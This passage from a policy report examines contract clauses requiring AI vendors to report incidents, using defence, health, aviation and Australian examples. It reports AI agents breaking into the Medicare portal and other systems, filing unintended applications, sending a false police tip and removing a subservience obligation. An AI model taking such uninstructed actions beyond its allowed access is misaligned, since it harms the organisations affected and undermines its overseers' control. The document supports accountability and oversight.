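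Before reporting became mandatory, few companies consistently used the government-wide database. A Senate investigation, quoted by the Defense Standardization Program, uncovered about 1,800 suspected counterfeits in the defence supply chain in 2009 and 2010, most of which apparently went unreported to the Defense Department or criminal authorities. Officials interviewed for GAO's *Defense Supplier Base* in 2010 said reporting to the database was low because of the perceived legal implications of reporting before a full investigation.

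GAO's *Counterfeit Parts* (2016) then examined reports from fiscal years 2011 to 2015, when the narrower defence rule was taking effect. The database received 526 reports of suspected counterfeits in those five years, more than 90% of them from contractors. Five companies filed 43% of all reports, with three distributors filing 103 and two manufacturers filing 122.

Most reports dated from 2011 and 2012, before the department's mandatory policy of 2013. Officials attributed the early surge to attention from Congress, and the later decline partly to more careful buying. GAO couldn't tell how much of the decline came from better buying and how much from poorer reporting. It also did not calculate how many reports met the 60-day limit, so the audit provides more evidence about missing reports than about late ones.

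Government agencies themselves often failed to report. GAO found 268 cases that defence staff had labelled as suspected counterfeits in an internal quality system. Only 10 (4%) had clearly reached the shared database. Some suspicions had quickly proved wrong, but officials admitted that at least some of the other cases should have been reported there. The Defense Logistics Agency, which buys most of the military's repair parts, was responsible for deciding on 148 of the cases and had submitted only one of the related reports GAO identified.

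That agency did not call a part counterfeit until a criminal investigation had confirmed it, which could take five to seven years. Meanwhile, it reported only that the part failed to meet its specification, and only to other government users. Other organisations met the 60-day limit by using a lower standard of proof. A Navy testing centre gave each piece of evidence a score and reported the part once the total passed a threshold, usually within a week to a month.

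Even when agencies did file reports, companies often couldn't read them. Of 43 government reports, 29 were visible only to government users, although industry accounted for 96% of all downloads. A customer that receives an AI vendor's notice could similarly keep it from reaching others. If a contract is meant to get reports into a shared database, the supplier should probably file them itself, or the customer should have a deadline for passing them on.

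### Fear of lawsuits and the value of anonymity

Contractors told GAO that they feared damaging relationships with suppliers or being sued if a suspected part proved genuine. Congress had protected defence contractors from civil liability for reporting counterfeit electronic parts if they made a reasonable effort to check the facts. Contractors disagreed about whether this protection was enough. The current FAR clause provides it only for electronic parts in defence contracts.

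In late 2010, the database temporarily accepted reports that did not name the supplier. Reporting rose, but contractors found these reports hard to act on because they often needed the supplier's name to find suspect parts in their own stock. Almost half of the 526 reports GAO analysed did not name the supplier. Several contractors suggested withholding the reporting company's name instead.

ERAI, a private company that tracks faulty electronic parts, received more than 4,000 reports of suspected counterfeits from 2011 to 2015, over seven times as many as the government database. ERAI and government officials largely attributed the difference to the anonymity it offers those who report. The comparison is rough because GAO did not check ERAI's data, the data also covers commercial suppliers, and many of ERAI's users are independent brokers with their own reasons to report. Still, confidentiality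 probably explains some of the difference.

Anonymity has not made everyone report. ERAI reported 748 parts in 2025, according to Akhoundov's *2025 Annual Report*. Independent distributors and testing laboratories supplied about 80% of the reports, original component makers 4%, and manufacturers of finished equipment less than 1%. The makers may see fewer counterfeits because they buy more from authorised sources. If AI followed this pattern, integrators and outside testers would supply most of the reports to an anonymous database, and model developers would supply few.

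### When near misses no longer count

The wording of a reporting trigger can exclude near misses. The US Energy Department required its sites to report suspected counterfeits to a central safety database. In 2011, it exempted any item that staff caught while inspecting a delivery, reasoning that a part nobody had installed could not hurt anyone.

The Department of Energy's *Suspect/Counterfeit Items Reporting Data* (2025) shows that sites filed an average of 89 reports a year from fiscal year 2004 to 2011. The count fell to 65 in 2012 and 31 in 2013, and has been 10 or fewer every year since 2018. Counterfeiting continued over roughly the same period, with US authorities' seizures of counterfeit and pirated goods rising from 7,255 in 2004 to a peak of 34,143 in 2017.

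The exemption can't explain the whole decline, because reports took several years to reach their lowest level and the department also let its programme offices keep some less serious reports in local systems. Still, the department concluded that its central database no longer gave a full picture, and it now sees potential benefit in a database that would include items caught at inspection. An AI clause that excluded faults found before they harmed anyone would lose the same kind of early warning.

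### Enforcement through the False Claims Act

The False Claims Act is the strongest legal threat to a federal contractor that conceals an incident. It imposes triple damages plus a penalty for each false claim. A company can be liable if it knew a claim was false, deliberately avoided learning the truth, or recklessly disregarded it. Whistleblowers can sue on the government's behalf and usually receive 15% to 30% of the money recovered.

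A late report does not automatically make an invoice false. The government has to connect the missed deadline to a claim for payment and show that it was material, meaning that it mattered to the decision to pay. In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), the US Supreme Court treated regular payment despite known violations as strong evidence that a requirement was not material. A contractor could therefore cite GAO's audit to argue that the department tolerated late reports. That argument would be weaker for a company that deliberately hid an incident, because the government would not have known about the violation.

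The Justice Department started its Civil Cyber-Fraud Initiative in October 2021 to target poor security, false statements about security, and failures to report incidents. Its best-known settlements concern the first two.

| Date | Company or institution | Amount | Main allegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | Aerojet Rocketdyne | $9 million | Misrepresented its compliance with security requirements |
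| September 2023 | Verizon Business Network Services | $4.1 million | Did not fully meet security controls for a federal internet service |
| May 2024 | Insight Global | $2.7 million | Failed to protect health information from Covid-19 contact tracing |
| October 2024 | Pennsylvania State University | $1.25 million | Did not implement required controls |
| March 2025 | MORSECORP | $4.6 million | Lacked required controls and left an inflated security score uncorrected |
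| May 2025 | Raytheon and Nightwing | $8.4 million | Used an internal system that lacked required controls |
| September 2025 | Georgia Tech Research Corporation | $875,000 | Lacked required controls and submitted a false security score |

MORSECORP's settlement is the most relevant to incident reporting. Among other failings, the company used an outside email host without ensuring that the host would comply with DFARS incident-reporting requirements. This was a failure to pass contract duties on to a supplier (flow-down), and the case did not depend on any incident having been reported late.

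The Defense Department's Inspector General followed the same pattern. HSToday's *Department of Defense Issues Report Critical of Contractor Cybersecurity Compliance* says the Inspector General supported five investigations under the initiative. One of the initiative's main aims is to check whether contractors certify their own security accurately. Investigators can compare a false score with the system it describes, but a contractor that fails to report an incident leaves no written statement to check, and fewer employees may know about the failure.

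A severe penalty deters less when the authorities seldom impose it. The earlier estimate that triple damages would make reporting worthwhile at a chance of discovery of about 3% assumed that the government would always recover the $15 million once it discovered the concealment. If it instead pursued only one such case in twenty, a rate invented for illustration, the expected penalty after discovery would be $750,000. A vendor facing a $500,000 reporting cost would then do better to stay silent unless the chance of discovery exceeded 67%.

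A court can reduce triple damages to double if a company tells the government within 30 days of learning of the violation, cooperates fully, and comes forward before any legal action or investigation it knows of. In its settlement with Verizon, the Justice Department gave the company credit for disclosing its own problems in writing.

### What statistics on delay measure

Published figures on notification delay often measure different intervals. For example, an attacker might enter a vendor's system on 1 March, the vendor might notice on 1 May and tell its customer on 1 June, and the public might learn of it on 1 August. The delay is 31 days from the vendor's discovery to the customer's notification, or 153 days from the intrusion to public disclosure.

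| Source | What it records | Starting point | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAO's audit of defence contractors | Time to the first report to the government | Discovery, as dated by the contractor | Incidents that contractors did not report |
| Australian privacy regulator | Time to notify the regulator | When the organisation became aware | Breaches unlikely to cause serious harm |
| US health department's public list | Date of the report to the department | None, since the list gives no discovery date | Breaches affecting fewer than 500 people |

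All three omit incidents that nobody reported, which can make suppliers look more punctual than they are. Suppose suppliers have 100 incidents, report 40 on time and 30 late, and conceal 30. Of the reports, 57% would be on time, but customers would have received timely notice of only 40% of incidents. If a stricter clause then led suppliers to report 20 of the concealed incidents, all late, the share of reports made on time would fall to 44%, even though customers would know about more incidents.

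### Australian figures

Australian businesses and government bodies reported 1,113 data breaches to the privacy regulator in 2024, up from 893 in 2023, according to the ANAO, the country's national audit office. The law gives an organisation 30 days to assess a suspected breach. If serious harm to someone is likely, it must then notify the regulator and those affected as soon as practicable. Reports can increase because of more breaches, better detection or greater willingness to report, and the totals don't show which.

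The ANAO's audit of Services Australia, which runs Australia's welfare and Medicare payments, shows how many privacy incidents fall below the reporting threshold. The agency recorded 6,042 incidents in the three years to June 2025. It reported 50 notifiable breaches in 2023–24 and 89 in 2024–25. Many of the other incidents were probably trivial, but outsiders can't check because the agency doesn't publish figures on them. The agency missed the 30-day limit for assessing possible breaches in the first two years and met it in the third.

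Services Australia also depends on other organisations to tell it when they lose the Medicare and welfare numbers it issues, but no formal arrangement requires them to. The agency learns of such breaches from the privacy regulator, the national cyber security centre, the media or the people affected, and can then only ask the organisation for details. The ANAO warned that criminals could misuse the data before the agency had assessed the risk.

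The organisation that the stray test agent entered (E) would be in much the same position. The Australian regulator supports a duty to notify Services Australia directly but says the government would have to specify who must report and at what threshold. Such a rule already exists for national health records, where organisations must notify both the regulator and the body that runs the system.

### Vendor breaches and direct breaches

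In US health data, vendors' breaches are hard to compare with their customers' own because the measured delay depends on when a study starts counting. Under HIPAA, a vendor has up to 60 days after discovering a breach to tell the hospital, and the hospital then has up to 60 days to tell patients, unless the vendor is legally its agent. If the vendor discovers the breach on 1 March and both use the full period, the hospital hears on 30 April and patients on 29 June. A study that counts from when the hospital learns of the breach will find a delay of 60 days, the same as for a breach in the hospital's own system, while one that counts from the vendor's discovery will find 120. Both organisations must act without unreasonable delay, so using the full period isn't always lawful.

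Breaches are also hard to count because a vendor can report on behalf of many hospitals, or each hospital can report separately. A single failure may therefore appear on the health department's list once or dozens of times. An average across the entries would give the most weight to vendors whose customers each filed their own report.

The cyberattack on Change Healthcare, which processes medical claims for much of the US health system, shows how late formal notice can come and how unreliable early figures can be. The company discovered the attack on 21 February 2024 and began sending customers formal notice of the data breach on 20 June, 120 days later. Customers had known from the start that its services were down, but not whose data had been taken. The company's first report to the health department, in July, put the breach on the public list but gave a placeholder figure of 500 people,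 while the final estimate was about 193 million.

### Separating the contract from the law

None of these audits or datasets isolates the effect of a contract clause. The DFARS duty appears in contracts, but the department imposes it by regulation and a contractor can't negotiate it away. HIPAA binds vendors directly as well as through their contracts with hospitals. If a vendor reports within 60 days, the data can't show whether it feared the customer, the regulator or a lawsuit.

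Comparing reports before and after a rule doesn't isolate the rule's effect. Reports to the parts database peaked before the department made them mandatory, but Congress had just been investigating the subject and buyers were changing their suppliers, so the later decline can't safely be attributed to the mandate. The Energy Department's figures are better evidence that a narrower reporting trigger reduces the number of reports, although that trigger was an internal rule and not a clause negotiated with a vendor.

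A fair test would compare customers that use the same AI model under the same laws, some with a notification clause and some without. Researchers would also need an independent way to find incidents, such as regular safety tests of each new version, so that they could count those that went unreported. GSA's clause on weakened safeguards could allow this comparison while some agencies still buy under older contracts, but only if the agencies record when each notice arrives and share the dates with researchers.

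## How lesser AI incidents have come to light

In June 2026, an AI agent broke into an Australian government website during OpenAI's internal training and evaluation. OpenAI emailed the responsible agency 83 days later, and the prime minister told the public two weeks after that. No known contract required OpenAI to send the email. In other well-documented cases, an academic, a newspaper, a state agency or the AI company itself made the incident public. In the clearest example of a supplier warning its customer, the analytics firm Mixpanel told OpenAI about a data breach in November 2025.

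Two of the cases only loosely fit the definition of a lesser AI incident. Mixpanel suffered an ordinary hack that affected an AI company's users. In New South Wales, a contractor put flood victims' details into ChatGPT, and a state privacy law may have required a report. The other cases involve actions by AI systems. Fischer and Presta (2026) write in *AI Goes Off Script* that no "breakout" by an AI agent has clearly met California's definition of a critical safety incident or the similar definitions in the New York and Illinois laws that take effect in 2027.

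### The Medicare portal

The agent's task was to research medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then got into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, which belongs to Services Australia, and retrieved both public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, which a minister released on 23 November at a senator's request, to reconstruct what happened next. OpenAI told Services Australia it had found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or other personal information.

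| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
| 10 September, 2.42 am | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September, 2.12 pm | The agency's staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the flaw and tell the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber agency | 88 |
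| About 19 September | The news reaches the prime minister's office and the National Cyber Security Coordinator | 92 |
| 22 September | Services Australia first asks OpenAI for details | 95 |
| 24 September | The prime minister makes the breach public | 97 |

Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which cites the Guardian, is the source for the information about the report to the Signals Directorate and the first request to OpenAI. Some accounts date the breach to 18 June because it was still that day in California.

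A notification clause could have shortened only part of this delay. OpenAI didn't know about the breach for up to 54 days. It found the activity while reviewing billions of old training and evaluation runs, a search it began after its agents hacked the software platform Hugging Face in July. A 72-hour deadline counted from 12 August would have expired on 15 August, 26 days before OpenAI sent its email. To shorten the earlier period, a contract would have had to require OpenAI to monitor its agents while they worked.

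OpenAI spent the next 29 days investigating. It has since said that it wanted to give the agencies a detailed account but should have shared preliminary findings sooner. The US defence clause favours speed over detail by requiring contractors to report whatever they can find out within 72 hours.

OpenAI also sent the email to the wrong place, an inbox meant for security tips from the public, which staff checked once a day. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary committee on 6 October that colleagues saw the breach as a technical matter and "wanted to contact the technical counterparties". Kwon conceded that it would have been better to go directly to government officials, according to White, in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*. Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, met OpenAI's chief executive,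 Sam Altman, earlier in September and said Altman had not mentioned the breach. A contract would normally name a person to notify, although somebody has to keep that name up to date.

The government was slow too. In its first email, OpenAI offered a briefing and supporting evidence, but Services Australia waited 12 days to ask for details. The PM&C review called the timeliness and method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate, but it also found that the government had designed its procedures for malicious attacks rather than novel incidents like this one. A customer that negotiates a right to early notice could similarly lose the benefit by responding slowly.

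### Whether any contract covered the breach

Contract terms probably played no part in this disclosure. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) says the access happened "during internal training and evaluation", so the agent was working for OpenAI and not for a customer. Neither Information Age's account of the emails nor the review's executive summary mentions a contract between OpenAI and Services Australia.

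An OpenAI contract with another department would not have helped Services Australia much. OpenAI's standard terms commit it to notifying customers only about incidents involving personal data it processes for them. The portal's files were on the government's own server, and OpenAI found no sign that the agent had reached personal data. The finance department's clause on significant events requires the supplier to notify only its own customer. Services Australia therefore had no contractual right to be told, like the organisation that the stray test agent entered (E).

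The government also had some leverage over OpenAI because the company wanted approval for a data centre. The 612-megawatt centre, which OpenAI and the Australian company NextDC plan to build in Sydney, still needed state approval in September, according to The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI* (2026). The review recommends that Australia keep encouraging AI companies to set up research and training there, partly to "maximise leverage" over them. A government could in principle approve a project only if the company promises to notify any public body that an agent affects, even one that is not a customer. Such a promise would come closer to covering the Medicare breach than any vendor agreement, but there is no sign that Australia has asked for one.

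The public heard nothing for two weeks after OpenAI's email. Staff in Canberra worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before the government was ready, but *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reported that the government revealed it. Because OpenAI had notified the government, the government could control when the public found out. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese described the breach in a speech at the United Nations, according to *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026). The government's disclosure led the premier of New South Wales to say that an OpenAI agent had also accessed a state crime-research database.

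### Mixpanel's warning to OpenAI

Mixpanel's software recorded how visitors used the website where developers manage their access to OpenAI's models. According to OpenAI's public notice, Mixpanel learned on 9 November 2025 that an attacker had got into part of its systems and copied a dataset. Mixpanel told OpenAI it was investigating, and on 25 November it gave OpenAI the affected data. OpenAI published its notice and began telling users the next day. The dataset contained names, email addresses and approximate locations, but no chats, passwords or payment details.

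Notification worked here. The supplier told its customer, OpenAI, which told the people whose data the attacker had taken. OpenAI waited 16 days for the dataset, then took one day to publish. A customer that knows only that its supplier is "investigating" can't tell its own users much. A contract could therefore set one deadline for the supplier to warn its customer and another for it to hand over the affected records.

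It is unclear whether Mixpanel's first warning was on time, because OpenAI's notice doesn't give its date and the two companies don't appear to have published their contract. If Mixpanel had accepted the supplier terms OpenAI published in 2023, the warning was due within 48 hours, or by about 11 November. Data protection law could also have required notice without undue delay for some of the data, so the contract may not be the only reason Mixpanel warned OpenAI.

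OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel after the breach and said it would review its other suppliers' security. In the earlier model, the threat of losing a customer encouraged honesty, but Mixpanel reported the breach and still lost the account. OpenAI may well have left because of the breach rather than the report, but another supplier could still conclude that reporting an incident might lead to losing a contract.

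The breach became public largely because so many people needed a warning. Criminals could use the stolen names and addresses to write convincing scam emails, and OpenAI could hardly alert all those users in secret. Mixpanel said publicly that it had contacted every affected customer, but it did not name them. Another customer, the cryptocurrency tax service CoinTracker, also told its users. If other customers kept quiet, outsiders would have had no easy way to find out.

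### Invented references in a Deloitte report

The false references in the invented case C closely resemble a real incident. Australia's employment department paid the consultancy Deloitte about A$440,000 to review a system that automatically penalises welfare recipients who miss obligations, and published the report on 4 July 2025. Chris Rudge, a welfare academic at the University of Sydney, found more than a dozen fabricated points attributed to colleagues, according to Accounting Times' *Deloitte AI debacle underscores need for government contract transparency* (2025). Rudge alerted the media, and the Australian Financial Review reported the errors in late August, about seven weeks after publication.

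A corrected version appeared on 3 October, 91 days after the first. Unlike the original, it disclosed that Deloitte had used a generative AI tool. Deloitte refunded part of its fee. The department said the changes did not affect the report's findings or recommendations, so the direct harm was mostly embarrassment and wasted money.

Deloitte had a consulting contract with the department, but a clause requiring it to report known errors might not have changed anything. There is no public sign that Deloitte knew about the invented references before Rudge found them, and if it didn't, the clause would not have applied. The company behind the model was even less likely to know about them. The tool ran on the department's own Microsoft cloud account, according to the corrected report, and standard AI terms leave it to customers to check outputs.

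A better clause here would require the consultancy to say where it used AI and to confirm that a person had checked each source. Checking all 141 references in the original report at five minutes each would have taken less than 12 hours, a small cost on a contract of this size. If the confirmation were false, the client could act on a clear breach of contract without having to prove what the consultancy knew about any particular error.

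Rudge could find the errors only because the department had published the report. As a specialist, Rudge recognised that colleagues had never written some of the works attributed to them, which an official in the department might have missed. Kaye Sklar of the Open Contracting Partnership told Accounting Times that open contracting data provides "a 'public' for public procurement", and suggested that academics could review consultants' reports for accuracy. If Deloitte had written the same report for a private company, the false references would probably have stayed in a confidential file.

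### Flood victims' data in ChatGPT

Between 12 and 15 March 2025, a contractor for the New South Wales government uploaded a spreadsheet about flood victims to ChatGPT. The victims had applied to a programme that buys back flood-prone homes or helps pay to rebuild and strengthen them. The state authority in charge announced the upload in a breach notice on 6 October, 205 days after the upload ended. Dissent (2025) noted in *NSW gov contractor uploaded Excel spreadsheet of flood victims’ data to ChatGPT* that the notice came out on a public holiday.

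The notice called the upload unauthorised. State law generally gives public agencies 30 days to assess a suspected data breach and requires them to notify the people affected if serious harm is likely. It is unclear how much of the 205 days passed before the authority discovered the upload, so the total doesn't show whether the authority met the 30-day deadline.

OpenAI had nothing to report under its usual terms, because ChatGPT had only received a file from a user. The contractor did have a relationship with the authority, and many government contracts require contractors to report privacy breaches. But here the duty to report would have fallen on the person who broke the rules, or on that person's employer. Either might not have realised that the upload was a breach, and would have had an obvious reason to keep quiet if they did.

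The authority could have learned sooner by monitoring its own network. Many organisations log or block large uploads to outside AI services. In the earlier model, such monitoring raises the chance of discovery, which makes a reporting clause more effective but also less necessary. Monitoring works only if the contractor uses the authority's equipment.

### What AI companies have published themselves

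OpenAI has also disclosed incidents voluntarily. On 16 September 2026, it published six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour by its models in the previous six months. It published them under a new policy, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which describes how the company tracks, investigates and discloses such behaviour. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reported that the company was also introducing a new internal process for reporting safety issues. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) reported that one of the six cases concerned an agent that removed an "obligation to be subservient".

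A month later, OpenAI disclosed four more incidents, which involved financial, medical and government data (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). Although OpenAI rated two of them "critical", it did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened.

Dye's model of silence suggests one possible reason for such openness. After the Hugging Face hack, OpenAI's critics had good reason to suspect other cases, so silence would have looked worse than usual. Public pressure and a wish to shape the coming rules could explain the reports equally well.

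The series falls short of a reporting duty because OpenAI decides which events qualify, how serious they are and when to publish. When it released the first six reports, it had known about the Medicare breach for at least five weeks and had told Services Australia six days earlier. Most Australians still learned of that breach from their prime minister. OpenAI may have had a good reason to let the government speak first, but readers of a voluntary series can't tell how many other incidents remain unpublished.

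Other companies' disclosures vary just as much. According to Fischer and Presta, Google took nearly two months to tell the public that Gemini had broken into three companies' systems during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only after *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. Google and the laboratory presumably had a testing agreement, but it is unclear whether it covered notifying the three companies.

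Anthropic disclosed several unintended actions by its models in October 2026. In one, a model that was supposed to use a practice form submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department. Anthropic itself reported this to the government. In another, a model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October (Hoefer 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). The police criticised the delay. As in the Medicare case, most of the delay came before the developer noticed the incident, so a short notification deadline would have made little difference.

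US agencies have since issued voluntary guidance, dated October 2026, that gives developers shared terms for such events. It defines a "control incident" as significant uninstructed actions by an agent that compromise its operator's policies, controls or security measures, even if they affect nobody outside the developer. The guidance also defines near misses and sets up channels for reporting them to three federal agencies. The definition of a control incident would probably cover the stray test agent (E) but not the blocked hijack (D), because it excludes actions that an attacker directs. The weakened update (A) might not count either, since it involves no action by an agent.

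Fuller reports also create legal risk. Hoefer points out that a candid account of what failed, and when engineers knew, could help a plaintiff or prosecutor as much as a safety researcher. Australia may increase that risk. Its government has accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). One is to consider criminal law reform, which could include an offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harmful conduct by their models. A company facing possible prosecution would have its lawyers review every incident report, which might make a voluntary series shorter and vaguer.

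OpenAI's handling of the Hugging Face hack shows how much a company under pressure can disclose voluntarily. OpenAI published a technical report, allowed an outside investigation and notified the EU's AI Office, although it is unclear whether the law required that notice. The AI Office still judged the disclosure insufficient. Fischer and Presta report that the office then began an investigation.

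### How the cases compare

The delays in the table have different starting points, so an average of them would mean little.

| Case | Contract linking the parties | When the affected party heard | When the public heard | Who made it public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal | None known | 83 days after the breach | 97 days after the breach | Australia's prime minister |
| Mixpanel | Supplier's contract with OpenAI | Date of first warning unpublished; data handed over 16 days after Mixpanel became aware | 17 days after Mixpanel became aware | OpenAI |
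| Deloitte report | Consulting contract with the department | No known notice before an academic found the errors | About 7 weeks after publication | An academic, through the press |
| New South Wales upload | Contractor's agreement with the state | Unclear | 205 days after the upload ended | The state authority |
| Gemini test | Unclear | Unclear | Nearly 2 months after the event | Google, after a newspaper's inquiry |
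| False police tip | None known | 2 to 3 months after the tip | 2 to 3 months after the tip | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's series | Varies by case | Varies by case | Often months after the event | OpenAI, in most cases |

The Mixpanel case had the shortest delay in the table and is the only one in which a supplier is known to have warned its customer. The contract may not explain the whole difference. Mixpanel knew exactly whom to call, and its figures start when it became aware, while the others start with the event or with publication. Counted from when OpenAI became aware, the Medicare notice took at least 29 days, compared with the 16 days that OpenAI waited for Mixpanel's data.

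No published case from 2026 appears to document an AI vendor notifying a customer of an agent's misbehaviour under a contract, but vendors may be sending such notices privately. Suppose a vendor's agent deletes a bank's records, the vendor tells the bank the next morning, and staff restore everything by lunchtime. The notification clause has worked as intended, and neither company has a reason to tell anyone else. The table above therefore can't be used to estimate how many such notices vendors have sent this year.

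The public cases therefore probably make contracts look less effective than they are, because long delays attract news coverage and prompt private notices rarely do. Governments are also overrepresented, partly because they publish reports and parliaments can force them to release emails. Outsiders know the Medicare timeline almost to the minute because a senator asked for the documents, but senators cannot demand emails between a software firm and a private customer in the same way.

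Some incidents are missing from the public record because vendors disclosed them only privately, and others because vendors hid them or never noticed them. Which group is larger can't be determined from the public cases.

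## Incident reporting in other industries and a clause drawn from it

US aviation has run a confidential system for reporting mistakes and hazards since 1976 and now receives about 10,000 reports a month, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). AI has no widely adopted system for reporting near misses, as Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues point out in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026). A contract can copy some of what makes pilots willing to report, but it can't protect a vendor from regulators or from lawsuits by third parties.

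### Lessons from nine industries

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) studies incident reporting in nine US industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. It compares reporting systems on seven design choices, which the table applies to aviation's confidential system.

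| Design choice | Options | Aviation's confidential system |
|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning from incidents, or holding someone accountable | Learning |
| Who reports, and to whom | Companies, workers, users or the public; a regulator or another body | Mainly aviation workers, to NASA |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security | Safety |
| Closeness to harm | Hazard, hazard in use, near miss or actual harm | Mostly hazards and near misses |
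| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | Voluntary |
| Anonymity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Confidential, and NASA then removes names |
| What follows a report | Sharing, public disclosure, investigation or penalties | Warnings and a public database |

Few incident reporting systems pursue both learning and accountability, because people who fear a fine don't volunteer information. A notification clause creates the same tension, because a customer wants to hear about faults but may also want compensation for them.

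Most of the incidents people can learn from are near misses. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm. The proportions for AI may differ, but a reporting law that covers only serious harm would probably miss most AI incidents too.

Wei and Heim also distinguish events from the conditions that make them possible. By that distinction, the weakened update (A) is only a hazardous condition until somebody receives a dangerous answer. People usually notice events by their effects, but often find hazardous conditions only by testing. A clause meant to cover the weakened update therefore has to mention safeguards and require tests.

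Vague thresholds help companies avoid reporting. When US rules left it unclear which defect documents carmakers had to hand over, manufacturers denied that defects existed or that they affected safety. One later recalled vehicles for the faults it had disputed. Some state laws exempted encrypted data from breach notification, and companies did not report breaches even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed this loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%.

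Most reporting mandates cover severe harm and leave near misses to voluntary systems. A reporting clause in a contract falls between the two, because a vendor can refuse to sign but has to report once it has signed.

Anonymity matters most to individuals who fear reprisals, but it makes follow-up harder. Most mandatory systems for companies record who reported. Legal protection may matter as much as anonymity, since 72% of physicians in one survey said they would be more likely to report if nobody could demand the reports in a lawsuit.

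### Why pilots report their own mistakes

On 1 December 1974, a TWA flight approaching Dulles airport in Virginia hit a mountaintop, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots but had no way to warn pilots at other airlines. An AI vendor that tells only one customer about a fault in a widely used model likewise leaves its other customers unwarned.

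The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates US aviation, asked NASA to run a reporting system because NASA has no power to punish pilots. A pilot fills in a form with a detachable strip for personal details. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts screen each report within five working days, and an analyst may phone the pilot for more information. NASA then returns the strip as proof of filing, removes identifying details and destroys the original report. It puts selected reports in a public database.

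If a report describes an urgent hazard, NASA alerts whoever can fix it, though it can't order a repair. After an alert in 2023, for example, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted marking that was hard to see in bad weather.

Pilots also get limited immunity. Under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), a pilot who accidentally breaks a rule avoids a fine or suspension by proving that they sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it. The waiver doesn't cover violations that involve a crime, an accident or signs of incompetence, or anyone the FAA has found in violation during the previous five years.

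The FAA can't use the report as evidence unless it concerns a crime or an accident, but it can still act on what it learns from other sources. Filing is therefore most valuable to a pilot who expects the FAA to learn of the incident anyway. In the earlier model of vendors' incentives, a high chance of discovery also made reporting worthwhile.

NASA runs a similar system for railways, but it has worked less well. Wei and Heim report that only 23 of about 800 US railroads joined, and that some left because they thought it ineffective. They doubt that AI developers would be keener, since developers compete closely and have few of the unions that help run other aviation reporting programmes.

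### Which conditions a contract can copy

A customer can offer a vendor limited immunity by promising not to cancel the contract or withhold payment over an accidental fault that the vendor reports on time, but it can't promise that a regulator will be as lenient. A contract between two companies also can't keep a report out of a lawsuit brought by someone else, which is the protection the physicians wanted.

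The parties can also name a neutral recipient for a redacted record. Private bodies can collect incident reports, at least on a small scale. The Air Charter Safety Foundation's *2025 ASAP Annual Safety Overview* counts 2,079 reports about 1,458 events in its aviation programme that year. But a contract between two companies can't create a recipient that the whole AI industry trusts, or fund one as the FAA funds NASA's reporting system.

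AI incident reports are harder to anonymize than aviation reports. An airport can repaint a marking without knowing which pilot misread it, but users of a faulty model need to know which model it is, and its name usually identifies the developer. A report can still omit the identities of the customer and the employees involved.

### AI incident databases and private agreements

Several public databases collect AI incidents. The AI Incident Database, launched in November 2020, accepts submissions from anyone and covers near misses. The OECD runs a monitor that scans news reports. Wei and Heim find that independent databases often lack the information people need to prevent similar incidents, partly because developers contribute little.

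*Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (2022) describes how the AI Incident Database built up a backlog of reports that didn't meet its criteria. The database's editors created a category for "issues", meaning harms that have not yet occurred or have not been detected. The weakened update would fit in that category, but the vendor has little reason to submit it and the customer may not be free to.

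Such databases are more useful for warnings than for statistics. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) points out that a rising count could mean AI has become more harmful or only that more people use it.

The best-known private information-sharing agreement is the Frontier Model Forum's, announced in March 2025. The Forum is an industry-supported non-profit whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* says that all its members signed. The agreement covers flaws in frontier models, threats to them, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm.

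Under the agreement, members may use the information they receive only for listed safety and security purposes. The list in the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) includes improving safeguards and planning incident response, but not warning customers. If an attacker had used a new technique in the blocked hijack (D), the six members could learn about it without the businesses that use their models finding out.

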